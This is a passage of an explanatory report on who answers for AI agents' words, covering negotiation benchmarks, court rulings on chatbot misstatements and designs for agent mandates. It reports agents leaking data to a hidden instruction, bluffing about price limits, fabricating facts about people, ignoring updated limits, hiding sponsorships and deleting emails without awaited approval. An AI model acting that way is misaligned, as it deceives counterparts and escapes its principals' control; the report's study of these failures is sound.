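| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive private fact | 3–33% |
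| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount the other side hasn't offered | 0–27% |
| Diligence | Not taking the matter higher when an institution refuses to move | 25–93% of such cases |

Liu tested 17 models that anyone can download, from companies including Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. An agent succeeded if it reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The best model succeeded in 75% of scenarios and the worst in 6%. A simple program that Liu wrote to follow the rules succeeded in 92%, so the task was possible. The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of these involved at least one breach, which a principal would miss if she judged her agent only by whether it got a deal.

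The other side in these negotiations is also a program with fixed rules, which lets Liu measure how much a principal loses when a secret leaks. The score for a deal is (v − r)/(v* − r), where v is the value of the deal, r is the principal's limit and v* is the best value a faithful agent could get. If Ana's limit is £7,000 and the best possible price is £8,000, a sale at £7,700 scores 0.7. Liu's rule-following program averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, every agreement fell to exactly that limit, which scores zero. This is a worst case, because the opponent always exploits what it learns.

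The other side's most effective trick was to hide an instruction in its message. In one negotiation, a fake automated compliance check demanded the customer's passport number and home address, and a Gemma model supplied both. Hidden instructions raised the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points, while false deadlines and invented legal limits, which often work on people, made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues describe a weakness related to hidden instructions, in which assistants built around a single user may treat someone else's words as that user's own.

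Some agents also failed to follow their principals' updated limits. In 30% of the situations, the principal set a stricter limit partway through the negotiation, and 13% of the agreements that followed met only the old limit. Ana and Ben had a similar problem in reverse, since Ana sold the car while her agent's promise to Ben still stood.

Ben would learn little from these scores about whether to believe the agent. Liu describes a way to check for false claims made to the other side but reports no results from it. The candour figures cover only what agents told their own principals. Nearly everything else in the table protects Ana, though the rule about authority also helps Ben, because without it he may reach an agreement that she can disown. Even an agent with a perfect score could tell him something false about the car, and the score wouldn't mean he had anyone to ask about it.

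The tests leave out the leading commercial models, and Liu switched off or reduced step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. Stronger agents may do considerably better. Liu also hasn't checked by hand whether the program detects leaks correctly.

People may find it hard to notice when their agent serves them badly. Liu notes that in Anthropic's Project Deal, the quality of the model affected the prices people got, but they didn't notice the difference. A more cautious agent may keep more of Ana's secrets but make fewer sales, which she might not want. Liu tried giving one Qwen model instructions from PrincipalBench, another 2026 test of loyalty. The agent committed fewer breaches, but the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

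### Bluffing about the price

Another test, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), looked directly at whether agents mislead each other. Language models bought and sold groceries such as rice and bananas, and each had a price limit it shouldn't cross. In some trials, both sides knew both limits, and in others, one or both knew only the range in which the other's limit lay. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and an offer at the same time. Once the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the price halfway between the two.

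GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, rated how honest each better-informed agent was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lying, 1 misleading but technically true, 2 withholding information without lying, and 4 helping the other side even at a cost. The five models, which also included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they had access to both limits and the other side didn't. In one negotiation, a seller that could have gone down to $1.29 offered the goods at $1.95 as a "fair price".

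These agents gained nothing from misleading the other side. The agent with less information usually got the better price. It tended to open with an extreme offer because it lacked information about the other's limit, while the better-informed agent opened more modestly and conceded more. When other models scored honesty, they ranked the conditions similarly but gave different absolute scores, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the figure of about 1.

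People can also disagree about how much of this behaviour is wrong. People who haggle expect each other to hide their limits, so Ben wouldn't feel betrayed to learn that Ana would have taken £7,000, but he would if he had been given a false accident history. The experiment measured honesty only about price limits, so it doesn't show that an agent willing to bluff about the price would also lie about the car.

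More troubling, training can make an agent less honest even when nobody rewards lying itself. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible from bargaining, and it became better at getting good deals but less honest. This resembles the die-roll study, where people used the dial to set a goal and left the cheating to the machine, except that here the developers set the goal and the training produced the dishonesty. If a selling app trained its agent this way, Ana could give honest instructions and still have an agent that misleads buyers.

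### When everyone has an agent

So far Ben has dealt with the agent himself, but he and everyone else involved may soon have agents of their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each person had a separate agent with groups in which one agent acted for everybody. The study used up to five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 77 scenarios. Some agents shared a computing budget or a queue for software changes, others booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and the rest arranged group meals and trips.

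The separate agents did worse than the single agent in all four settings, even when they could message each other. In the computing budget setting, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. In the clinic, when information about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams found a place for the urgent patient and rebooked the displaced one 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the single agent. In 80% of the cases where the team failed an urgent patient, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information often wasn't the reason.

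The meal and trip scenarios are the closest to an agent passing on someone's wishes. In each, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the team did. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the shared order or booking in a way that went against the request, for example by removing something the person had asked for.

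Agents also made up facts about people. Paliskara and colleagues counted a claim about a person as a fabrication if the information available to the agent didn't support it. In an invented example, an agent tells the others that Priya is happy to eat at nine when nobody has asked her. The researchers found at least one fabrication in 58% of the runs with Opus 5 and 53% of those with Sonnet 5. These are percentages of runs, not of statements, and each run may contain many messages. A Claude model identified the fabrications, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. They also couldn't show that the fabrications caused the poor results.

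Still, this is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring false statements about the people involved, and it reveals a problem that Ana and Ben didn't have. If Priya's own agent says she is happy to eat at nine, the others can at least hold her to it or ask her about it. If another person's agent says so, it is hard to tell whose statement it is, because Priya never authorised that agent to speak for her and the person it represents may never have heard of her request.

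A request can get lost even when nobody says anything false. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But the message had reached that agent's working text before the agent acted in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Runs were much more likely to meet the request when the message arrived in time. In reruns of failed cases, 73% of Opus 5 runs met the request when the agent had to read all its messages before paying, compared with 46% without that rule.

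Suppose Priya needs to eat at six because of her medication, but the table is booked for nine. Her agent passed on the request, but the agent that booked the table hadn't read it yet. Neither Priya nor the friend whose agent booked it did anything wrong, and each can truthfully say that their own agent did what they asked. If one friend had phoned the restaurant for the whole group, Priya would know to ask him why he hadn't checked with her first.

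## Who answers in law for what an AI agent says?

A court can hold Ana to her agent's words by treating the agent as her representative, under rules that judges developed for brokers, lawyers and other human go-betweens. Or it can treat the agent as a tool, so that anything the agent sends counts as sent by Ana. The rules for representatives are older and subtler, but lawmakers and courts have so far mostly treated AI as a tool.

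### How one person binds another

Suppose Ana hires a human broker, Leo, to sell the car. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes the standard American definition, under which Leo becomes her legal agent when she shows that she wants him to act for her and under her control, and he agrees. He then has actual authority to do what she told him, plus whatever he reasonably understands the job to require. If she tells him to send a document overnight for no more than $100, he may choose the courier. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

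Actual authority depends on dealings between Ana and Leo that a buyer can't see, whereas apparent authority depends on what Ana has led the buyer to believe. If she names Leo in the advertisement as the person to deal with, and brokers commonly reserve cars, Ben may reasonably assume that Leo can reserve this one. Leo's promise then binds Ana even if she had privately forbidden it. But the belief has to come from something Ana did, so Leo can't give himself authority just by claiming to have it.

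If Leo had neither kind of authority, Ana can still ratify what he did by accepting it afterwards with knowledge of the important facts. Her silence can count as acceptance if anyone who objected would have spoken up. Ana's endorsement makes the words hers only from then on under the philosophical account of proxy speech, but a court treats a ratified deal as authorised from the day Leo made it, though not at the expense of someone who has bought the car in the meantime.

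Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that Leo owes Ana duties such as loyalty and care, and is also personally liable to outsiders for his own negligence, fraud or misrepresentation, even when he acts within his authority. So if he carelessly invents a clean accident history, Ben may be able to sue both him and Ana. In common-law countries Leo is usually also liable for claiming an authority he doesn't have, so if he makes a promise that Ana can disown, Ben can still sue him.

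### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Software can't fill Leo's role, because it can't agree to act for Ana and nobody can make it pay the extra $50. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the argument by Cheong and colleagues, notes that AI agents cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence. Programming an AI agent to behave dutifully doesn't place it under a legal duty.

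It is also unclear whose agent the AI would be. Agency law assumes that one person instructs another, but Cheong and colleagues point out that the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the app's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. Ana's selling app might push for a high price because its owner takes a commission. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. They also describe agents that handed over 124 emails containing bank details and medical records because a stranger said the request was urgent.

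These failures are weaker evidence than the legal points. Human brokers also take kickbacks and fall for tricks, and they are still legal agents. Better models may also fail less often. But even a perfectly loyal model would have no property for a court to take. A legislature could change that by making AI systems legal persons that can own property. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that they would still be unfit to be legal agents, because several companies would still control them.

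Its own solution is to look for a company that can be the legal agent. In its example, a fictional literary agency called LitAI uses AI to pitch manuscripts to publishers. LitAI is the author's agent and takes full responsibility for whatever its software sends. Similarly, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, which did the work through its software. This approach doesn't help when Ana runs an agent on her own computer, with no company acting for her.

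### The agent as a tool

American lawmakers faced a simpler form of the problem when computers began to order goods from one another. In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model statute that nearly every US state has since adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Despite the name, the drafters considered it a tool, and wrote in their comments that people are generally responsible for the results of using a tool because it has no will of its own. For example, if a firm's computer orders parts when stocks run low, the order counts as the firm's.

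The drafters were thinking of programs that followed preset rules, but they foresaw software that could learn and "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They left the courts to interpret the definition if that happened.

Under the *Automated Transactions* section of the Minnesota Statutes, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. So the law may find a contract even when, on most theories of promising, neither Ana nor Ben promised anything.

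The Act also protects people who make mistakes when dealing with a machine. Suppose Ben means to offer $7,300 but types $7,800, and Ana's agent accepts at once. If the agent gave him no chance to catch the mistake, he can get out of the deal, as long as he tells Ana promptly, returns anything he has received and hasn't benefited from it. He loses this protection if the agent first asks, "You are offering $7,800, is that right?" Ana has no such protection when her own agent makes a mistake, and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

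UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, applies the same approach to AI in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which binds nobody until a country enacts it. The parties may agree on who a system's actions are attributed to. If they haven't, each action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and she can't avoid this merely because the result surprised her. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If Ana uses a selling app, these tests can give different answers, since the app's owner controls most of the settings. But she uses the app to sell her car and gets the money, so the agent's messages to Ben are probably attributed to her.

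| | Human broker | AI agent treated as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Words Ana authorised | Bind her | Count as hers |
| Words she did not authorise | Bind her if she made the broker's authority look real, or if she ratifies them | Usually still count as hers |
| Who else Ben can sue | The broker | Only a provider or deployer that was itself at fault |
| Who owes Ana loyalty and care | The broker | Not the software, though she may have a claim against its provider |

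Treating the agent as a tool largely removes the distinction between a bad spokesperson and a rogue one. This helps Ben, because he doesn't need to know what instructions Ana gave. But he has only one person to sue, when he might have had two, and Ana bears a risk she could have shared with Leo.

The model law includes an exception that countries can choose to adopt. The other side can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. If Ana's agent sells her £8,000 car for £80, Ben can't hold her to the sale. A promise to keep the car until Friday is too ordinary for the exception to apply. The exception probably wouldn't have helped Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the expensive sponsorship in Davos, either. Even if he couldn't have expected the deal, nothing in the published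 account suggests that the Swiss businessman should have known he didn't expect it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the refund within a week.

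The airline refused. An employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Reports of the case often present that description as the airline's own claim.

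Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal found all of this proved. It reasoned that the chatbot is part of the airline's website, that the airline is responsible for everything there, and that customers have no reason to check one part of the website against another.

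The tribunal calculated that the bereavement fares, with taxes and charges, would have cost C$979.48, and awarded the C$650.88 difference from the price paid. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't produce them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a well-drafted term could have protected the airline.

The ruling is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. The tribunal said that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot, though the airline had given it no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. In effect, the tribunal inferred carelessness from the wrong answer. This helps customers, who can't inspect a company's software, but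 companies can learn little from the ruling about how much care would have been enough.

### A clinic's invented specialists

A German court reached a similar result and gave much fuller reasons. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company whose managing directors are two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes. When asked again in different words, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Each answer ended by offering an appointment.

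When the association complained, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and then changed it so that it could no longer use the German word for a specialist doctor. The company admitted the error but refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the error recurred. In court it argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind the answers. It also argued that it had trained the chatbot only on accurate material and that the public knows AI makes mistakes.

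On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this. It accepted that nobody had decided on any individual answer, and that outsiders can't follow how such a system produces its answers. But Aesthetify had decided to put the chatbot on its website, and the ease with which it fixed the problem showed how much control it had. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already held a company responsible for contracts that its software assembled without human involvement, and the judges saw no important difference between the cases. The law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* summarises the ruling as treating the answers as the company's own conduct.

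The judges also found that the argument about AI's mistakes counted against the company. They said that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a company that expected its customers to distrust the chatbot would hardly have installed it. They did not decide what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop describing the two doctors in these ways and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000, and the court could also detain the managing directors for up to six months. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court held the two doctors responsible, but the order is against their company. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling was not yet final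 in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Aesthetify had argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the false answers. The judges didn't need to establish the cause to issue their order, which protects future patients from the false titles. But the trial gave earlier patients no better explanation of why the chatbot had given false answers.

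### When the defendant blames the machine

DLA Piper found no comparable American ruling as of mid-June 2026, but California's legislature has ruled out the defence that failed in Canada and Germany. Under AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

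AB 316 removes one defense but creates no new liability, so a claimant still has to prove that the defendant did something wrong. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. Arguing that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent would say is close to the defense the law forbids, and Blycha and colleagues think it should fail too. They argue that a person only has to be able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and that after so many published incidents everyone knows agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

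That argument works well for Ana's agent, since a false answer about a used car is an obvious risk. It is less convincing for the attack on Scott Shambaugh, at least in February 2026, when few people had heard of an agent writing an article about someone who had rejected its code. Yao adds that AB 316 doesn't settle how a user and a developer should divide responsibility. If Ana and the app's owner each blame the other, Ben may have to wait while they argue.

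### Lawyers who don't check

Lawyers carry a stricter and more personal responsibility. The High Court of Justice's *R (on the application of Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases in which false material had reached the court and lawyers had used AI, or the court suspected they had. In the Ayinde case, about housing for a homeless man, a barrister's written argument cited a nonexistent decision, El Gendi. The reference number given for it belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates.

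The judges said that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. They compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility when using a trainee's work. A court can criticise the lawyer publicly, make her pay the costs she has caused or refer her to her regulator, and the judges thought that criticism alone would rarely be enough. A lawyer can be held in contempt of court, which can lead to prison, only if she knew that the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true.

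This is close to what Sparrow and Flenady mean by vouching. The court also considers whether the lawyer gives a prompt, full and truthful explanation, which neither Moffatt nor the German consumers received. But the lawyer owes these duties largely to the court, and has them because she belongs to a profession that can expel her. Ana, as a car seller, belongs to no such profession, so no professional body can expel her for failing to read her agent's messages.

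### Ana's two messages in court

Suppose Ben pays £8,000 for the car because the agent told him it had never been in an accident, but its real history makes it worth only £6,500. In England a buyer like Ben can usually claim damages or undo the sale, unless the seller had reasonable grounds to believe what she told him. Ana would find it hard to show that she had such grounds, because she never saw the statement. She would owe Ben £1,500 if damages were calculated as the tribunal calculated Moffatt's, by subtracting the market value from the price paid.

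Fraud would be much harder to prove, because someone must have known the statement was false or not cared whether it was true. Perhaps Ana knew about the accident but not the message, and the agent sent the message without knowing about the accident. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the English Court of Appeal found no fraud where a house's owner knew of its defects but the agent who misdescribed it did not. A seller who deliberately kept her agent ignorant would be in a different position. When drafting its model law, UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what the user of an automated system knows or intends. One suggestion was to look at how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which it was used, but UNCITRAL left the matter to judges. Until they settle the question, a seller who tells her agent nothing about the car may be safer from a charge of fraud than one who writes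 her own messages.

In the original story, however, Ana sold the car to someone else. The false statement cost Ben nothing, so he can't claim damages for it, but Ana still owes him a correction.

Ben's claim over the reservation would probably fail in an English court even if Ana had typed every word herself. In *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), a man offered to sell his property and promised in writing to keep the offer open until 9 a.m. on Friday. On Thursday he sold it to someone else. The Court of Appeal held that he was free to do so, because the would-be buyer had given nothing in return for the promise and had learned of the change of mind before he accepted. German law protects buyers better, since it generally binds a person to her offer until the deadline she has set.

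If Ben had paid the agent a £50 deposit to keep the car for him, he would have given something in return for the promise. Ana could not then get out of the deal just by saying that no human had reviewed it, at least where rules like those of Minnesota or UNCITRAL apply. But the car has gone, and a court would be unlikely to take it from an innocent buyer. It would probably award Ben his deposit and whatever extra he had to pay for a similar car. The promise gave him the power to refuse when Ana asked to be released, but by the time a judge hears the case, he can get only money in place of that power.

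### Disclaimers

Some sellers will try to avoid all this with a notice. A notice saying that no reservation binds the seller until she confirms it herself should work in law, as it does morally, provided Ben sees it before he relies on the reservation. Similarly, UNCITRAL's model law lets the parties agree on whose actions a system's outputs count as, including through the rules of a platform that both have accepted.

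Notices that an AI may make factual errors are less dependable. The Hamm judges gave no weight to the public's supposed awareness that AI gets things wrong. English law lets a seller exclude liability for misrepresentation only where the exclusion is reasonable, and answering a direct question about accidents while disclaiming the answer in small print would be hard to call reasonable.

Disclaimers are more likely to hurt Ana. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability or keep disputes out of court. She could owe Ben £1,500 for her agent's mistake, while her contract with the app's provider limits what she can recover from it to a month's subscription fee.

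### Too little money, or nobody to sue

Moffatt represented themself, paid C$125 in fees, which the airline had to reimburse, and won about 15 months after first asking for the refund. Few people would go to that trouble over Ben's £40 train ticket. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and without a copy of the message Ben might not be able to prove that anyone had reserved the car for him. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* is little help to him, because it stops a sender from enforcing a record that she prevented the recipient from keeping, and here the recipient is the one who wants to enforce it.

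The German case shows a partial remedy for small losses. The consumer association could sue without finding a patient who had lost money, and one injunction covers everyone who uses the chatbot afterwards. But the injunction doesn't compensate anyone the chatbot has already misled, and the rules it enforced are for businesses, so they wouldn't apply to someone selling her own car.

Every rule so far also works only if the injured person can find a defendant. To treat an agent's words as those of "the person who uses the system", a court has to know who that is. Even with all of these statutes, Shambaugh would not have known whom to sue in February 2026. He might have brought a claim against an unnamed defendant and asked a judge to make the websites involved reveal the account holder's details, but that would have required time and money from a volunteer, and the details might have been false.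 Blycha and colleagues call the wider problem the "legal attribution gap". The technical systems that agents use to identify themselves can show that someone authorised an agent to connect to a service, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the right to give it the job.

Agency law has long dealt with hidden principals, because people care whom they are doing business with. A human agent who conceals that he is acting for someone else is normally bound by the contract himself, which gives him a reason to mention his principal. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have neglected this side of agency, and that AI agents should disclose whom they represent. An AI agent can't be bound in the principal's place, so someone else has to make sure it discloses who the principal is.

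Existing disclosure laws mostly require telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act as passed set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. A California law that took effect in 2019 made it unlawful to hide that a bot is a bot in order to deceive someone online into a purchase or a vote. UNCITRAL's model law adds no disclosure duty and leaves the matter to each country.

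Under the European rule, Ben might see a line saying "You are chatting with an AI assistant." He would then know to ask for the car's papers. He still wouldn't know whether Ana had told the agent it could reserve the car, or whether she would ever see his reply.

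## How can an agent be built so that someone answers for its words?

A notice that Ben is chatting with an AI doesn't tell him who has promised him the car, what that person owes him or who can cancel the promise. Computer scientists who design systems of interacting programs have had a notation for these details since the 1990s. The notation makes it easier to see what each proposed safeguard has to supply.

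### A notation for who owes what

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, describes a commitment as a relation between a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, who receives the commitment. It exists within a group, such as a marketplace, whose rules apply to it and which can settle disputes. A later version, in Singh's *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), leaves out the group and adds a condition:

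C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

If the condition comes true, the debtor owes the creditor the result. For example, C(Ana, Ben, Ben pays £8,000, Ben gets the car) means that Ana owes Ben the car once he has paid. An unconditional commitment has "true" in place of the condition. Six operations change a commitment.

| Operation | Effect | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Starts the commitment | The debtor |
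| Discharge | Satisfies it by bringing about the result | Usually the debtor |
| Cancel | Withdraws it, as far as the group's rules allow | The debtor |
| Release | Frees the debtor from it | The creditor or the group |
| Assign | Makes someone else the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the group |
| Delegate | Makes someone else the debtor | The new debtor or the group |

A commitment ends if Ben releases Ana from it or if Ana cancels it. Ana has done nothing wrong if Ben releases her, but whether she may cancel depends on the group's rules. In the 2019 version, a debtor who delegates a commitment is still ultimately responsible for it, so if Ana's brother agrees to hand over the car and forgets, Ben can still complain to Ana.

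In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, Singh separates dialectical commitments, which are about what is the case, from practical commitments, which are about what someone will do. A stock quote could be dialectical, if it states the price, or practical, if it is an offer to sell at that price. The message about the accident is a dialectical commitment, and the message about Friday is a practical one.

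Programmers have to word the reservation so that selling the car early violates it. Singh writes in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that a debtor violates a commitment when its condition has come true and the result doesn't follow. Suppose a programmer writes the reservation as C(Ana, Ben, Ben pays by Friday, Ben gets the car). If Ana sells the car to someone else on Thursday, before Ben has paid, the software records no violation. If Ben then hears of the sale and doesn't pay, the software never records one. The version that matches what the agent told Ben is C(Ana, Ben, true, nobody else gets the car before Saturday). It has no condition to wait for, so Thursday's sale violates it at once.

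The notation doesn't show how Ana became the debtor. Singh holds that commitments can exist whatever the parties believe or intend, while Owens holds that nobody promises without meaning to. A programmer could also list the agent as the debtor, and Ben would then have a correctly written record of a commitment that nobody will keep. Before Ana is listed as the debtor, something else must connect her to the agent and show that she let it make promises like this one.

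### Connecting an agent to a person

One existing format for identifying agents is the "agent card", a file that lists what an agent can do and who operates it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, notes that operators write these cards themselves and no third party vouches for the agent, so a dishonest operator can put anything on its card.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets a higher standard, which it calls "know-your-agent" after the checks that banks make on customers. Under this standard, anyone dealing with an agent should be able to verify its identity, principal and authority on the spot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that cover only stated tasks, expire and can't pass from one agent to another. In practice, companies that sell agent platforms issue identifiers in their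 own formats, and the American standards institute NIST has begun work on identity for agents. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a draft US bill under which agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission. The register would help Ben find the company behind Ana's app, but it wouldn't help him find Ana herself.

A verified link between an agent and a person gives a listener somebody to question, blame or sue. Scott Shambaugh had nobody to hold responsible when an unknown person's agent attacked him. But the link can also expose people who have good reasons for privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. If different services can tie the agent's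 requests to the same person, somebody could work out both the condition and the job search. Flanagan adds that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A restaurant, for instance, could check that an agent may pay a £20 deposit without learning who is coming to dinner.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that splits the information needed to identify an agent's principal between two government agencies. One knows the person's verified identity, and the other knows which pseudonym the agent belongs to. Neither agency can identify the principal alone, and businesses that deal with the agent learn nothing about the principal's identity. A legal authority can identify the principal by compelling both agencies to disclose what they know. He, Shan and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations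 that run the system, concede that a state could misuse this power. They also warn of "straw principals", people who lend their names to agents that someone else controls. The team planned to launch the system publicly in the third quarter of 2026.

Under such a system, a court might eventually have given Shambaugh the operator's name. But that evening he needed to reach the operator and ask for a retraction, which doesn't require a name. Newspapers used to give advertisers box numbers and forward the replies, so that advertisers could stay anonymous. A registry of agents could forward complaints in the same way and disclose the operator's name only to a judge.

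### A mandate that Ben can read

Even if Ben knows that the agent is Ana's, he needs to see its mandate, the record of what it may say and commit to for her, to know what she lets it promise. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains how the European Union's digital identity wallets could carry a mandate. An official electronic attestation might state that "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", and a shop could verify it online. The attestation could also limit how long the agent's authority lasts and what the agent may do. When Rida wrote in December 2025, the EU was still introducing the wallets, and it was unclear whether people would commonly use them for agents.

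Payment companies have worked out the details for purchases in the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, a published specification that originated at Google. Suppose Ben wants his agent to buy him a car while he is at work. He signs an "open" mandate with constraints, such as an estate car for no more than £8,000. When the agent finds one at £7,800, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase. The seller's software compares the two mandates and would reject a car at £8,100. Ordinary code makes the comparison, not a language model, so clever wording can't get the more expensive car approved. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that its last attempt failed, which stops it from buying two cars on one permission.

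Mastercard and Google have developed a related record called Verifiable Intent. It links the cardholder's identity and instructions to what the agent did, and shows each party only the details it needs. Fourez (2026) announced it in March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, and said that Mastercard would build it into its own agent payment service in the following months. Showing only some details would suit Ana too, because Ben should be able to see that her agent may reserve the car for three days, but not that she would accept £7,000.

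These systems mainly protect sellers and banks from buyers' agents, but Ben is a buyer dealing with a seller's agent. The same technique could protect him if Ana signed a mandate letting her agent reserve the car for one buyer. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes software that checks an agent's authority before each commitment and sets aside part of the principal's limit before letting the agent act. If the limit is one reservation, an agent that has promised the car to Ben has no reservation left for Cara. Ben could check all this before buying his train ticket, and Ana could no longer claim that she had never allowed reservations.

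Mandates work less well for factual claims. Code can check that £7,800 is less than £8,000, but it can't check "never been in an accident" against what actually happened to the car. A mandate could at least restrict where the agent gets its facts, for example by letting it describe damage using only an inspection report or Ana's own answers.

Mandates also don't help when nobody checks them. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, one of the most widely used standards for connecting agents to other software, makes authorisation optional. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) warns that some agents will work through a person's ordinary browser, where a service can't tell them from the person. Ben can't ask to see an agent's mandate if he thinks the agent is Ana. A marketplace could address this with a rule that any reservation sent from a seller's account binds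 the seller, whether a person or an agent typed it.

### Approving promises and labelling facts

Ana could also approve each promise before it goes out, as users of Meta's Muse do with emails. When an AP2 user approves a particular purchase, the request appears on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, so the agent can't show the user one thing and submit another.

The check has to be outside the agent, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to wait. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that in February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta told her agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, and it deleted emails anyway. If the app holds back every reservation until Ana presses a button, the agent can't make one without her approval.

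A common objection is that the seller will press the approve button without reading the message, even if the app holds back only promises and statements about damage. A more specific question might help. "Has the car ever been in an accident?" takes about as long to answer as "Approve this message?", but she can't answer it truthfully without thinking about the car. It may also discourage lying, since people in the die-roll experiments were most honest when they had to report each number themselves. A seller with £1,000 at stake may be less honest than someone reporting dice for cents, but if she does lie, she is clearly responsible for it.

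Ana would still not see most of the agent's sentences before they went out, but labels could show Ben which ones she had seen. One might read "Ana confirmed this on Tuesday", another "From the inspection report of 3 May", and a third "Written by the agent, not checked". Ben could ask Ana for her reasons in the first case and look at the report in the second. In the third, he would know to find out for himself or insist that Ana answer. The app would have to set the labels from its own records, because an agent that can invent an excuse about moving house could invent a confirmation too.

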